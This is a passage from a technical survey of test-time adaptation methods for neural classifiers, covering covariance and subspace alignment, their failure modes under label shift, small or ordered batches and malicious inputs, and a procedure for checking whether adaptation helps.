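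A variant called TACT-adapt uses TACT's predictions as labels to train the network by backpropagation, with an added loss from SHOT, an earlier adaptation method. This loss rewards predictions that are individually confident but spread across the classes. TACT-adapt reached 83.70% on Camelyon17. On ImageNet-R it reached 48.81%, but SHOT reached 48.79% without any trimming, so the trimmed predictions added almost nothing. They made a much larger difference on CivilComments, where SHOT's worst-group accuracy fell to 13.93% and TACT-adapt reached 71.98%.

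Because each input provides its own copies, TACT works with very small batches. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy was 43.53% with one image at a time and 43.59% with batches of 64. By contrast, SSA, which matches means and variances, performed worse than the unadapted network with batches of eight.

The copies make TACT slow, since the network has to process each one. On Birdcalls, T3A took about 8 seconds, while TACT took 112 seconds with 128 copies and 324 seconds with 512. Memory use was 0.7 GB, 1.8 GB and 5.4 GB respectively. For the traffic camera, 128 copies would mean running the network 129 times for every vehicle.

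## Aligning whole subspaces and covariances

TACT removes a few directions, and SSA adjusts the mean and variance along each stored direction separately. Other methods correct all the directions together by mapping one set of principal directions, or one covariance matrix, onto another. They can undo a shift that mixes directions, which SSA cannot detect, but their corrections can also be wrong in more ways.

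### Subspace alignment and CORAL

Both ideas come from domain adaptation, where the developer can still train a new classifier after seeing the target.

Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, extended a method they had introduced a year earlier. They run PCA on the source features and again on the target features. Let the columns of Xₛ and Xₜ be the leading directions of each. The matrix M that brings XₛM as close as possible to Xₜ is

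M = XₛᵀXₜ.

The method projects source features onto the aligned basis XₛM = XₛXₛᵀXₜ and target features onto Xₜ. It trains a classifier on the source coordinates and applies it to the target coordinates. This assumes that source and target have roughly the same labelling rule.

Subspace alignment projects each source feature onto the source subspace and then measures it along the target directions, without rotating the feature itself. Suppose each basis has one direction and the shift has rotated it by 60°. A source feature with coordinate 4 along the old direction has coordinate 4 cos 60° = 2 along the new one, but a target picture of the same vehicle has coordinate 4. *Joint Geometrical and Statistical Alignment for Visual Domain Adaptation* (2017) makes the same criticism in general terms, noting that the source and target sets can still have different variances after alignment.

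CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the variances too. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, transform each centred source feature z into

Cₜ^(1/2) Cₛ^(−1/2) z,

where Cₛ and Cₜ are the source and target covariance matrices. The factor Cₛ^(−1/2) whitens the features, giving them variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The factor Cₜ^(1/2) recolours them with the target covariance. In practice, Sun and colleagues add the identity matrix to both covariances for stability, then train a classifier on the transformed features.

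With hand-designed image features, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 45.9% with subspace alignment and to 46.7% with CORAL. With features from a deep network fine-tuned on the source, subspace alignment lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 59.4%, while CORAL raised it from 65.5% to 69.4%.

At test time the head is already trained, so the correction has to run the other way, whitening the target features and recolouring them with the source covariance:

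z′ = Cₛ^(1/2) Cₜ^(−1/2)(z − μₜ) + μₛ,

where μₛ and μₜ are the two means. Sun and colleagues found that this direction worked less well. They suggest that a classifier trained on transformed source features benefits from the structure of the target as well as the labels of the source.

### What the covariances leave open

Applying any rotation or reflection R between whitening and recolouring leaves the resulting covariance unchanged. A small example shows how much the choice of R matters.

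Suppose the centred source features are (2, 1) and (2, −1) for lorries and (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) for cars, and the head predicts a lorry when the first entry is positive. The shift triples the second entry, so the target features are (2, 3) and (2, −3) for lorries and (−2, 3) and (−2, −3) for cars. The variance of the first entry stays at 4, while that of the second rises from 1 to 9. The table gives three corrections, each of which restores the source covariance.

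| Choice of R | Correction of (x, y) | Lorries after correction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x, y/3) | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 4 of 4 |
| Swap the axes | (2y/3, x/2) | (2, 1) and (−2, 1) | 2 of 4 |
| Flip the first axis | (−x, y/3) | (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) | 0 of 4 |

Each correction turns the batch into exactly the four source features, so no statistic of the unlabelled data can distinguish the corrections. The flip swaps lorries and cars, as in the example of the 180° turn.

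A program that pairs principal directions by their rank in variance would swap the axes here, because the first axis varies most in the source and the second varies most in the target. CORAL avoids this mistake by using symmetric square roots. When the two covariance matrices share their principal directions, as they do here, CORAL's correction also moves the features least on average of all the corrections that match the covariances, which makes it a sensible default for a mild shift.

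### Test-time Correlation Alignment

You, Lu and Huang (2025), in *Test-time Correlation Alignment*, adapt CORAL to the case where the operator has no source statistics. Their method, LinearTCA, uses the most confident test features as a substitute for the source:

1. Compute the feature and predicted probabilities of each test input. Its uncertainty is the squared distance between those probabilities and a prediction that puts probability 1 on the top class.
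2. Keep the k features with the lowest uncertainty. You and colleagues call these the pseudo-source.
3. Compute the mean μ̂ₛ and covariance Ĉₛ of the pseudo-source, and the mean μₜ and covariance Cₜ of the test features.
4. Find a matrix W for which WᵀCₜW is close to Ĉₛ.
5. Replace each feature, written as a row, with (z − μₜ)W + μ̂ₛ and pass it to the unchanged head.

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.015, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.38.

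The closed-form solution for W in *Test-time Correlation Alignment* has its exponents reversed. In one dimension, with a target variance of 4 and a source variance of 1, it gives W = 2 and increases the variance to 16, whereas the correct W is 0.5. The error doesn't affect the results, because the experiments use gradient descent to find W. There are many solutions, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts.

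The theory by You and colleagues has two parts. The first bounds the distance between the pseudo-source covariance and the true one. This bound requires source data around every test input, a network whose features never change abruptly, and a head that is nearly linear over short distances. It is then small if the selected predictions are confident and correct. They rely on earlier experiments for the link between confidence and correctness.

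The second part bounds the target error by the sum of the lowest achievable target error, a term that grows with

√(‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + ‖Cₛ − Cₜ‖²),

a sampling term, and 2γ. Here γ is the joint error from the work of Ben-David and colleagues, the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier achieves. You and colleagues treat γ as a constant and conclude that aligning the covariances reduces the error. But alignment changes the target features, so it can also change γ. When the flip swaps lorries and cars, the means and covariances match perfectly, but every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1. The term 2γ is then 2, and the bound guarantees nothing.

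On CIFAR-10-C, the theory's main prediction held. As the test covariance moved closer to the pseudo-source covariance during optimization, it also moved closer to the true source covariance, and accuracy rose steadily.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles.

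| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.84 | 62.01 | 50.80 | 14.70 |
| Batch statistics | 82.65 | 62.05 | 73.70 | 27.59 |
| LinearTCA | 83.59 | 63.66 | 60.96 | 16.07 |

LinearTCA does slightly better than batch statistics on changes of style. It does much worse on corruptions, probably because batch statistics correct every normalization layer, while LinearTCA acts only on the last feature, after the corruption has passed through the whole network. LinearTCA is more useful for a vision transformer, which has no batch-normalization layers. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 71.48% to 77.26% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 39.83% to 41.37% on ImageNet-C. Averaged over three networks, the gain on ImageNet-C was 1.37 points (You et al. report 4.51 in their text, which doesn't match their table).

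The lack of source statistics explains little of the remaining error. Replacing the pseudo-source with the true source distribution raised accuracy by only another 0.56 points on PACS and 0.93 on OfficeHome. You et al. suspect that many real shifts are nonlinear. In a synthetic test, LinearTCA aligned the data well after a nearly linear shift but only partly after a nonlinear one. Replacing the linear map W with a three-layer network raised accuracy on PACS from 83.59% to 84.70%.

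The pseudo-source may also contain too few features or come mostly from one class. On OfficeHome, LinearTCA worked best with k = 10. If that is the total number of features, as the formula suggests, their covariance has rank at most 9, and matching it exactly would confine all the test features to at most nine dimensions. Gradient descent may avoid this by stopping before the match is exact. Class imbalance causes a different problem. If the traffic camera's most confident predictions are mostly cars, the pseudo-source contains little of the variation that separates cars from lorries, and its mean lies close to the car features. Shifting the whole batch to that mean would push some lorries across the decision boundary.

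LinearTCA adds only about 0.08 seconds to a four-second run of the vision transformer. It can also process one picture at a time, because it accumulates its estimates over the stream. Run this way on the artistic images of OfficeHome, it raised accuracy from 56.45% to 58.61%. If the pictures return to normal, the operator can drop W and recover the original model. Keeping W lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 92.36% to 91.16%.

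You et al. also applied LinearTCA to the output of other adaptation methods. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, this combination improved on the best of those methods by 0.02 points. The largest gain was 4.95 points, for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10-C. With CLIP, LinearTCA alone raised accuracy on OfficeHome from 80.28% to 83.77%.

### Whitening without recolouring

A simpler correction only whitens the test features, so it needs no source covariance. But the head was trained on features that were not white. Suppose nothing has shifted, the two feature entries have variances 4 and 1, and the head predicts a lorry when they sum to more than zero. The feature (2, −1.5) has a sum of 0.5, so the head correctly predicts a lorry. Whitening turns the feature into (1, −1.5), which has a sum of −0.5, so the head now predicts a car.

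Khan, Syed and Bukhari (2026), in *Technical Note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry*, measured how whitening affects accuracy on corrupted images. On seven CIFAR-10-C corruptions at moderate severity, whitening lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78.72% to 36.39%. It lowered the accuracy of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, from 84.89% to 33.76%. On three ImageNet-C corruptions, CLIP fell from 54.45% to 32.49% and DINOv3 from 38.18% to 15.61%.

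Khan and colleagues suggest that whitening disrupts the similarities between features and class prototypes that these models rely on. Estimation error probably makes the disruption worse. If they whitened with batches of 512 images, the batch size they used for their own method, the covariance of CLIP's 512-dimensional features would have at least one zero eigenvalue and many small ones. Whitening divides by the square roots of these eigenvalues, which amplifies directions that contain mostly noise.

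It isn't clear whether whitening can help an ordinary supervised network. In Khan and colleagues' main table, it lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C by 18.96 points, but in their breakdown by corruption, it raises accuracy in all 14 cases, by about four points on average. They used an earlier version of the trained network for some tables, which may explain part of the conflict.

Khan and colleagues' own method, ZFGA, replaces the covariance with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to changes in the feature along each direction. For a softmax classifier, this matrix is proportional to the covariance of the class prototypes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. With ten classes it has rank at most nine, and it gives no weight to directions that don't affect the prediction. ZFGA whitens the test features with the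 matrix from the test batch and recolours them with one from clean reference data. They acknowledge that their matching equation has other solutions and leave the consequences to future work.

ZFGA did not lower average accuracy on any of the three networks, but the size of its benefit is uncertain. For CLIP, the gain is 3.31 points in one table and 0.27 in another, although accuracy without adaptation is almost the same in both.

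### Rotating the class means

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Space Rotation with Basis Transformation for Training-free Test-Time Adaptation*, leave CLIP's features alone and rotate a set of class means. Their method, SOBA, works as follows:

1. Treat CLIP's prediction for each test picture as its label. For each class, keep a queue of up to 16 features whose predictions have the lowest entropy.
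2. Compute the mean of each queue and the average covariance within the queues.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of that covariance, place them in the columns of Q, and multiply each class mean by Q.
4. Compare the test feature with the rotated means, multiply the resulting scores by a weight, and add them to CLIP's own scores.

SOBA updates the means and covariance after every 10% of the test images. Like nuisance attribute projection, it uses the variation within classes, but it keeps all directions.

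Step 3 has a problem as described, because rotating both the features and the means would leave every dot product unchanged and so could not alter a prediction, while rotating only the means compares vectors in two different coordinate systems. Suppose the mean for lorries is (1, 0), the mean for cars is (0, 1), and the features vary most along the second axis within each class. The first eigenvector then lies along the second axis, so Q swaps the two entries of each mean, which turns each class's mean into the other's. A lorry with the feature (0.9, 0.1) now scores 0.1 for lorry and 0.9 for car.

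The reported results are still good. On ImageNet and four of its variants, average accuracy was 61.20% for CLIP, 64.63% with the queues and ordinary class means, and 66.23% with SOBA. On ten specialised datasets, the averages were 64.59%, 67.13% and 69.32%. The published formulas don't explain these gains, so the code may do something more. For example, it might also divide by the eigenvalues, as Gaussian discriminant analysis does, since Ding and colleagues borrow that technique's assumption that all classes share one covariance.

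Ding and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it depends on predicted labels. Accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the queue size, which they attribute to the addition of images that are easier to confuse.

### SubTTA and the angles between subspaces

STS moves the embeddings of the class names towards agreement with the image. SubTTA, from *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps the text embeddings fixed and moves the image features, trying to bring their principal subspace closer to that of the class names.

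Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on, up to the dimension r of the subspaces. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the text and image subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of AᵀB. The chordal distance d combines the angles θ₁, …, θᵣ into one number:

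d² = sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θᵣ = r − ‖AᵀB‖²,

where ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB.

For example, let the text subspace be spanned by the first two of three axes, and the image subspace by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87). They share one direction, and their remaining directions are 60° apart, so the squared distance is 0 + 0.75, or equivalently 2 − (1 + 0.25).

SubTTA computes the text basis once and repeats the remaining steps for each batch:

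1. Embed a phrase such as "a photo of a lorry" for each class and keep the r leading principal directions.
2. Update a running average of the image covariance, which starts from the text covariance, and compute its r leading directions.
3. Take one gradient step on the image encoder's normalization layers to reduce d².
4. Recompute the image features and project them onto the text subspace.
5. Take another gradient step on a loss from an existing method, such as entropy, and classify the pictures.

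The chordal distance doesn't depend on how the directions within each subspace are ordered, so SubTTA avoids the mistake of pairing directions by variance. But matching subspaces constrains the features even less than matching covariances does. The distance stays at zero even if the image features rotate within the text subspace until pictures of lorries lie beside the word "car".

The table shows accuracy in per cent at the highest severity. Mint, Bao and colleagues' method, groups features into clusters. Zeng and colleagues used Mint's loss in step 5 for their main results.

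| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.16 | 35.78 | 24.54 |
| SubTTA without step 5's loss | 68.87 | 40.12 | 25.87 |
| Mint | 70.20 | 42.41 | 29.18 |
| SubTTA with Mint's loss | 76.33 | 44.49 | 32.15 |

Alignment and projection alone help most on CIFAR-10-C and do little on ImageNet-C. Adding them to Mint gives gains of two to six points. With Tent's entropy loss, SubTTA improves results on both CIFAR benchmarks but scores 24.98% on ImageNet-C, slightly below Tent alone at 25.18%. The gains are also small, averaging 0.56 points, on natural changes such as drawings and artistic renditions.

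The running average is essential. When Zeng and colleagues computed the image directions from only the current batch, SubTTA without a further loss scored 61.15% on CIFAR-10-C, the same as unadapted CLIP. This fits spiked covariance theory, since a single batch is a small sample. When adapting to one picture at a time, they therefore kept a memory of recent features, and the gains fell to between 0.1 and 0.8 points. They call this setting episodic, although the memory carries information from earlier pictures.

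### What the class names leave out

SubTTA assumes that the class names span the directions that matter for the task. In support, Zeng and colleagues found that correct predictions tended to have smaller principal angles and image features with more of their squared length in the text subspace. Both measures got worse as the shift became more severe.

CLIP's scores are dot products between image features and class-name embeddings, so feature components orthogonal to all of those embeddings don't affect the scores. If the r directions kept in step 4 span all the class-name embeddings, projection alone changes no prediction. It can matter only by dropping weaker text directions or by changing the features that the loss in step 5 uses. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, projection without alignment made Tent worse, which they attribute to entropy minimization reinforcing confident mistakes.

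The alignment in step 3 relies more on the assumption, because it treats every difference between the two subspaces as an error. Clean pictures of traffic also vary in light, background and viewing angle, which the words "car", "van" and "lorry" don't express, so the leading directions of the pictures need not match those of the text. Angles measured on clean pictures would be a safer target than zero, but measuring them would require source data.

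The number of class names also limits the useful dimension of the text subspace. If r is larger than the number of classes, the extra directions are arbitrary, because the text covariance is zero along them.

The wording around the class names also matters. Zeng and colleagues tried eight templates with the same class names, and SubTTA without a further loss improved accuracy with all of them. But on CIFAR-10-C the gain ranged from 1.20 points for "a {class} in a video game" to 9.95 for "a origami {class}". They suggest averaging several templates, or adding back a fraction of the original feature after projection in case it contains useful information that the class names don't capture.

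## Checking whether adaptation helps or harms

Any of these corrections can lower accuracy, and an operator without labels may not notice. *On Pitfalls of Test-time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten early methods and found that none could handle every common kind of shift, even with ideal tuning. Results also varied greatly with the pre-trained model. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measured several of these failures in more detail.

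Most of this evidence concerns batch statistics and entropy minimization rather than PCA methods. It is still relevant to PCA methods that use the same quantities. SSA matches batch means and variances, TALOR subtracts a batch mean, and ELaTTA minimizes entropy. But few people have directly tested whether the results carry over to these methods.

### Changed class proportions

Suppose one principal direction separates lorries from cars. In the source data, the two classes are equally common, lorries score around +2 and cars around −2, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. The head predicts a lorry when the score is positive, which gives an error of 2.3%.

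If lorries rise to 90% of the traffic and nothing else changes, the unadapted model still has an error of 2.3%, but the mean score moves from 0 to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. A method that matches means subtracts 1.6 from every score, which moves the mean score for lorries to 0.4 and for cars to −3.6. The head then misses 34% of the lorries, and the total error is about 31%.

Matching the variance as well doesn't fix this. The source variance is 5 and the new variance is 2.44, so the method multiplies every recentred score by √(5/2.44) ≈ 1.43. No score changes sign, so every prediction stays the same.

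The damage grows quickly as the proportions become more unequal.

| True share of lorries | Error after recentring | Predicted share, no adaptation | Predicted share, recentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 60% | 57% |
| 70% | 8.1% | 69% | 62% |
| 80% | 17% | 79% | 63% |
| 90% | 31% | 88% | 59% |
| 100% | 50% | 98% | 50% |

The last two columns show a warning sign that needs no labels. The unadapted model's predictions follow the change in traffic, while recentring pulls the predicted share back towards the source's 50%. A real displacement of the features would also make the two models disagree, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a traffic count, to tell whether the adapted model is wrong.

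Recentring can still reduce the error under label shift if the displacement is large enough. If darkness has also lowered every score by 3, the unadapted model misses most lorries and its error is 76%. Recentring still gives an error of 31%, because it removes the displacement along with the change in the class mix.

Measurements of brain activity show both outcomes. In Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024), in *SPDIM*, each example is a short stretch of electroencephalography (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp. The features include a covariance matrix C for each stretch. Recentring computes an average matrix C̄ for each person or session and replaces C with

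C̄^(−1/2) C C̄^(−1/2).

This resembles the whitening step in covariance alignment, but it acts on one matrix per example and involves no PCA. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model of EEG, recentring removes the differences between people's recordings if the class proportions are the same for everyone. If the proportions differ, a term that depends on them remains and moves every example, as the 1.6 does in the traffic example.

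The next table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. In the movement tasks, people imagined moving parts of their body. The skewed versions of these tasks had a minority-to-majority ratio of 0.2. The sleep recordings had naturally unequal proportions of sleep stages.

| Task | No recentring (%) | Recentring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement, new session, balanced | 76.8 | 80.0 |
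| Movement, new session, skewed | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Movement, new person, balanced | 60.3 | 69.6 |
| Movement, new person, skewed | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| Sleep stages, healthy people | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Sleep stages, patients | 66.3 | 64.9 |

Skewed classes turned recentring's gain of 3.2 points into a small loss when the test data came from a new session with the same person. When the data came from a new person, recentring still gained 6.4 points despite the skew, probably because people differ more from one another than one person's sessions do. Balanced accuracy can also understate the harm. In the traffic example, balanced accuracy after recentring is 83%, but ordinary accuracy is 69%, because most of the vehicles belong to the class whose accuracy falls.

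SPDIM corrects the overshoot with one extra matrix per person or session. It chooses the matrix so that individual predictions are confident but the predictions overall are spread across the classes. This raised balanced accuracy to 73.5% for healthy people and 69.9% for patients. However, the objective favours equal class shares, and sleep stages don't take up equal shares of a night. Li and colleagues also warn that noise and outliers can make the method shift the data in the wrong direction.

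For PCA methods, the 31% error was calculated, not measured. TALOR's small losses under label shift don't contradict that figure, because they come from the test with 1,000 classes.

### Ordered streams and small batches

Class proportions that are stable over a day can still vary widely from batch to batch. If a convoy fills a whole batch with lorries, recentring moves their mean onto the decision boundary and half the predictions are wrong, as in the last row of the traffic table.

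Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured this effect on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They combined batch statistics with averaging the predictions for each picture and its mirror image. This worked well when the four styles arrived in blocks or mixed together. When the same pictures arrived grouped by class, accuracy fell to 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unadapted network. A benchmark that shuffles the pictures would not have shown this failure.

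Video naturally produces ordered streams because consecutive frames show the same object. *ADVMEM* (2025) introduces a benchmark of short sequences like this, with corruptions that can vary in strength over time. Methods that keep a memory of past inputs performed poorly when the memory started in a bad state, although they should suit such streams. Running averages like those of LinearTCA and SubTTA should also reduce the effect of order if the classes balance out over the averaging period, though this is an inference. A long average will also respond more slowly to a real shift.

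Small batches cause a milder version of the same problem, because their class mix varies by chance. In the example with equally common classes, recentring with batches of 64 raises the average error from 2.3% to 2.7%, and batches of eight raise it to about 6.3%. With a single input, the batch mean is the input's own score, so recentring always gives zero. Estimating the components from a small batch also adds sampling error.

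SSA uses PCA, and its poor results with batches of eight are direct evidence of this. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reports a smaller effect for batch statistics on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions, with accuracies of 82.27% for batches of 32 and 83.62% for batches of 512. Tent's accuracy peaked at 85.06% with batches of 128 and fell to 84.77% with batches of 512, possibly because larger batches mean fewer gradient steps for the same number of images.

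A developer can detect both problems without labels by placing the same picture in several different batches. If the model's prediction for that picture keeps changing, it depends too much on the other pictures in the batch.

### Unknown classes

Inputs from classes the network has never seen also move the batch statistics. Suppose lorries and cars are equally common among the known vehicles, but a quarter of the pictures now show trams, which score 6 along the same direction. The batch mean rises to 1.5, and subtracting it raises the error on the known vehicles from 2.3% to about 15%, although those vehicles look the same as before.

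A plot of the scores can show whether the shift is common to all pictures or comes from an unknown class. A common shift moves every cluster, whereas an unknown class adds a cluster and leaves the old ones in place. Distance from the source subspace may also separate known from unknown inputs, but an unknown class can lie inside that subspace, as the trams do here. TALOR's soft split into known and unknown inputs is one response to this problem.

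### Confident errors under entropy minimization

If a model is shown a car and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "lorry" and 0.4 to "car", the entropy of its prediction is 0.67. Raising the probability of "lorry" to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, which is an improvement by the measure the method optimizes, but it raises the loss on the correct label, −log p(car), from 0.92 to 2.30.

Entropy minimization is most likely to do harm when there is little to correct. In the CIFAR-10-C study, Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and batch statistics alone did so in 7. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. Tent tended to lower accuracy more than batch statistics alone in these cases. At the lowest brightness severity, for example, it lost 1.14 points, compared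 with 0.79 for batch statistics.

Accuracy can fall much further when a method adapts too many parameters. When Li and colleagues tuned the whole EEG network with SPDIM's objective, balanced accuracy on the sleep data was 27.1 points lower than when they tuned only the extra matrix. The objective's term for spreading predictions across classes did not prevent this.

ELaTTA suggests that PCA methods have the same weakness, because its accuracy fell below the unadapted model's when the entropy search ran too long. In more severe failures, the model predicts the same class for almost every input. Falling entropy therefore doesn't show by itself that adaptation is helping, and the operator should also check how varied the predictions are.

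### Hostile inputs

An attacker may try to spoil the predictions for other people's inputs. Take a batch of 64 in which 63 scores along one component have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker's input lies 20 standard deviations out. The batch mean becomes 20/64 ≈ 0.31, and the variance becomes

(63 × 1 + 400)/64 − 0.31² ≈ 7.1.

A method that matches the source mean of 0 and variance of 1 then subtracts 0.31 from every score and divides the result by √7.1 ≈ 2.67. Suppose an ordinary picture scores 2 along this component and −0.8 along another, which the attack does not affect, and the head predicts a lorry when the two scores sum to more than zero. The sum was 1.2 before the attack. Afterwards the first score is 0.63, so the sum is −0.17 and the head no longer predicts a lorry.

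For SSA, this one input would produce a loss of about 2.7 along the attacked component before weighting, compared with 0.53 for the real shift in the earlier example. Because SSA takes a gradient step instead of matching exactly, the effect on one batch might be small, but it would carry over to later batches. Nobody appears to have attacked a PCA method this way.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked batch statistics and several self-training methods. Their attacker knows the model, sees the other inputs in the batch, and uses gradients to design malicious images. With ten such images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, the attacker made the model give a chosen wrong label to an untouched image in at least 92.8% of attempts. In another attack, 20 malicious images raised the error on the untouched images from 47.8% to 79.0% for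 batch statistics and from 45.5% to 75.0% for Tent.

Blending in stored training statistics offers some protection. In the worked example, giving the stored values a weight of 0.6 lowers the variance from 7.1 to 3.5. The two scores then sum to 0.21, and the prediction stays correct. Wu and colleagues found that a weight of 0.6 preserved most of the benefit of adaptation on ImageNet-C. Combining this weighting with the use of stored statistics in some of the last normalization layers cut the attack's success by about half for a standard model. A larger number of malicious images could still overcome the defence.

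In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) studied a weaker attacker who uses a different model to prepare small changes to the test images. Their defence, SAFER, makes four altered copies of each image, all with some smoothing or frequency filtering. It discards the copy whose features agree least with the others, averages the remaining predictions, and passes the result to an existing adaptation method. The table shows average accuracy on PACS, in per cent.

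| Method | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.35 | 53.08 | 27.83 |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.59 | 80.12 | 75.82 |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.55 | 80.75 | 79.83 |

Without adaptation, average accuracy was 80.1% on clean images and 37.6% when every image was attacked. Tent therefore gained about five points on clean images but lost about ten under attack. The effect varied between styles, and on cartoons Tent did better than the unadapted network even under attack.

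Koziak and Guo found that simple JPEG compression achieved most of SAFER's improvement, and that an attack designed with knowledge of SAFER's random alterations defeats SAFER. Another proposed defence, replacing batch means with medians, did not help Tent when every image was attacked, which makes sense because a median resists bad values only when they are a minority.

A simple check is to recompute the batch statistics, leaving out each input in turn. In the worked example, removing the attacker's input reduces the variance from 7.1 to 1. Several coordinated inputs could escape this check, since removing any one of them would change little. Methods that process each picture separately, such as STS and the basic form of ELaTTA, avoid this kind of attack, although an attacker can still alter the picture being classified.

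### A checking procedure

Most of the checks need only labelled source data held out from training. Artificially corrupting this data leaves its labels unchanged, so it provides labelled shifted data without any new labelling.

1. Compare the method with no adaptation and with batch statistics, using the same inputs in the same order. If the network has no batch-normalization layers, compare it with simple recentring of the features. Report each condition separately, because an average can hide losses like those of TTAwPCA on blurred pictures.

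It also helps to count the correct predictions that become wrong, which Zhang and colleagues call new errors. They define net batch harm as the total increase in error over the batches that got worse, divided by the number of test inputs. On the class-ordered PACS stream, net batch harm was 32.4 points while overall accuracy fell by 28.3 points, so improvements in other batches must have offset about four points of harm.

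In *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026), changes that overturned a right answer had much smaller margins between the competing classes than successful corrections. Keeping the original prediction in near-ties may therefore prevent some new errors. If decisions have a deadline, the comparison should include it, as the *Tempora* (2026) benchmark does.

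2. Run the method on unshifted data. Here the best possible correction is usually close to none, so a clear drop in accuracy means that the method is responding to sampling noise or to ordinary variation between inputs. Mild corruptions belong in this test too, since most of the losses on CIFAR-10-C occurred there.

3. Vary the class proportions, the batch size and the order of the inputs, first one at a time and then together. For the traffic camera, this could mean streams with 5%, 40% and 90% lorries, batches of 1, 8 and 64, and vehicles either shuffled or grouped by class. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls such conditions "wild". Its tests include changing class proportions, single inputs and mixtures of several shifts, whereas its "mild" tests use shuffled batches with one kind of corruption.

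4. Measure how much of the displacement lies in the principal subspace. Estimate each picture's displacement d from its clean and corrupted versions, and compute

   Σ‖Pd‖² / Σ‖d‖²,

   where P projects onto the principal subspace. For the displacement (1, −0.5, 2) in the earlier example, with the first two axes kept, the share is 1.25/5.25 ≈ 24%. A method that moves features along the kept directions needs a high share, while a filter that discards the other directions needs a low one. Chance alone gives a share of about 16/768 ≈ 2% for 16 directions out of 768.

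A large displacement may not affect the class scores, so the developer should also check whether removing Pd from the corrupted features restores the predictions. This gives an upper limit on how well a correction along these directions can work, because it avoids any error in choosing the coefficients. If the limit is low, a better search for coefficients will not help. Replacing each d with the average displacement then shows how much a correction shared by the whole batch could achieve.

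5. Fix the settings before looking at any test labels. The developer can choose them on some artificial corruptions and test them on others, which shows whether they transfer to a shift that played no part in the choice.

6. Monitor the method in use, and reset it or switch it off when the signs point to harm.

### Choosing settings with few or no labels

Several published results, including those for TACT and ELaTTA, rely on settings chosen with labels that an operator wouldn't have.

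Choosing the setting with the highest measured accuracy also overstates its accuracy. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a developer measures each on its own sample of 500 pictures. Each measurement has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the best of the 20 will look about four points better than it is. The bias is smaller if the settings are measured on the same pictures, and it is almost negligible with 50,000 pictures. Even then, the chosen setting may suit only the corruptions used to choose it.

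Zhao and colleagues found it extremely hard to choose settings for online methods because the updates from one batch affect the results on later ones. A higher learning rate might improve results on the first ten batches but leave the model in a worse state for the next thousand. A comparison of settings must therefore run each one over a long stream from the same starting point.

If the operator can label a few pictures during use, it may be better to use the labels to decide when to adapt. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replaying a fixed set of PACS predictions in which always using the adapted model lost 5.80 points. They labelled three pictures per batch and used the adapted model only if it made fewer mistakes on them than the unadapted model. Excluding the labelled pictures, this gained 1.79 points over no adaptation when they chose the pictures on which the predictions differed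 most, and 0.94 points when they chose pictures at random.

The labelled pictures must be representative of the stream. Suppose adaptation gains two points overall but loses three in daylight, and the operator labels only daytime pictures. A larger sample then makes the operator more certain of the wrong choice, which is not to adapt. Zhang and colleagues derive a general form of this result for biased samples.

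### Estimating the error without labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed a monitor that needs no labels from the test stream. It treats a prediction as uncertain if the probability of the top class is below a threshold. The error rate is then

share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share confident but wrong.

The operator can observe only the share of uncertain predictions, so the monitor replaces the second term, the share of uncertain but right predictions, with its value on labelled source data and drops the third, the share of confident but wrong ones. The result is a lower bound on the error if, on average over the stream, the second term exceeds its source value by no more than the size of the third.

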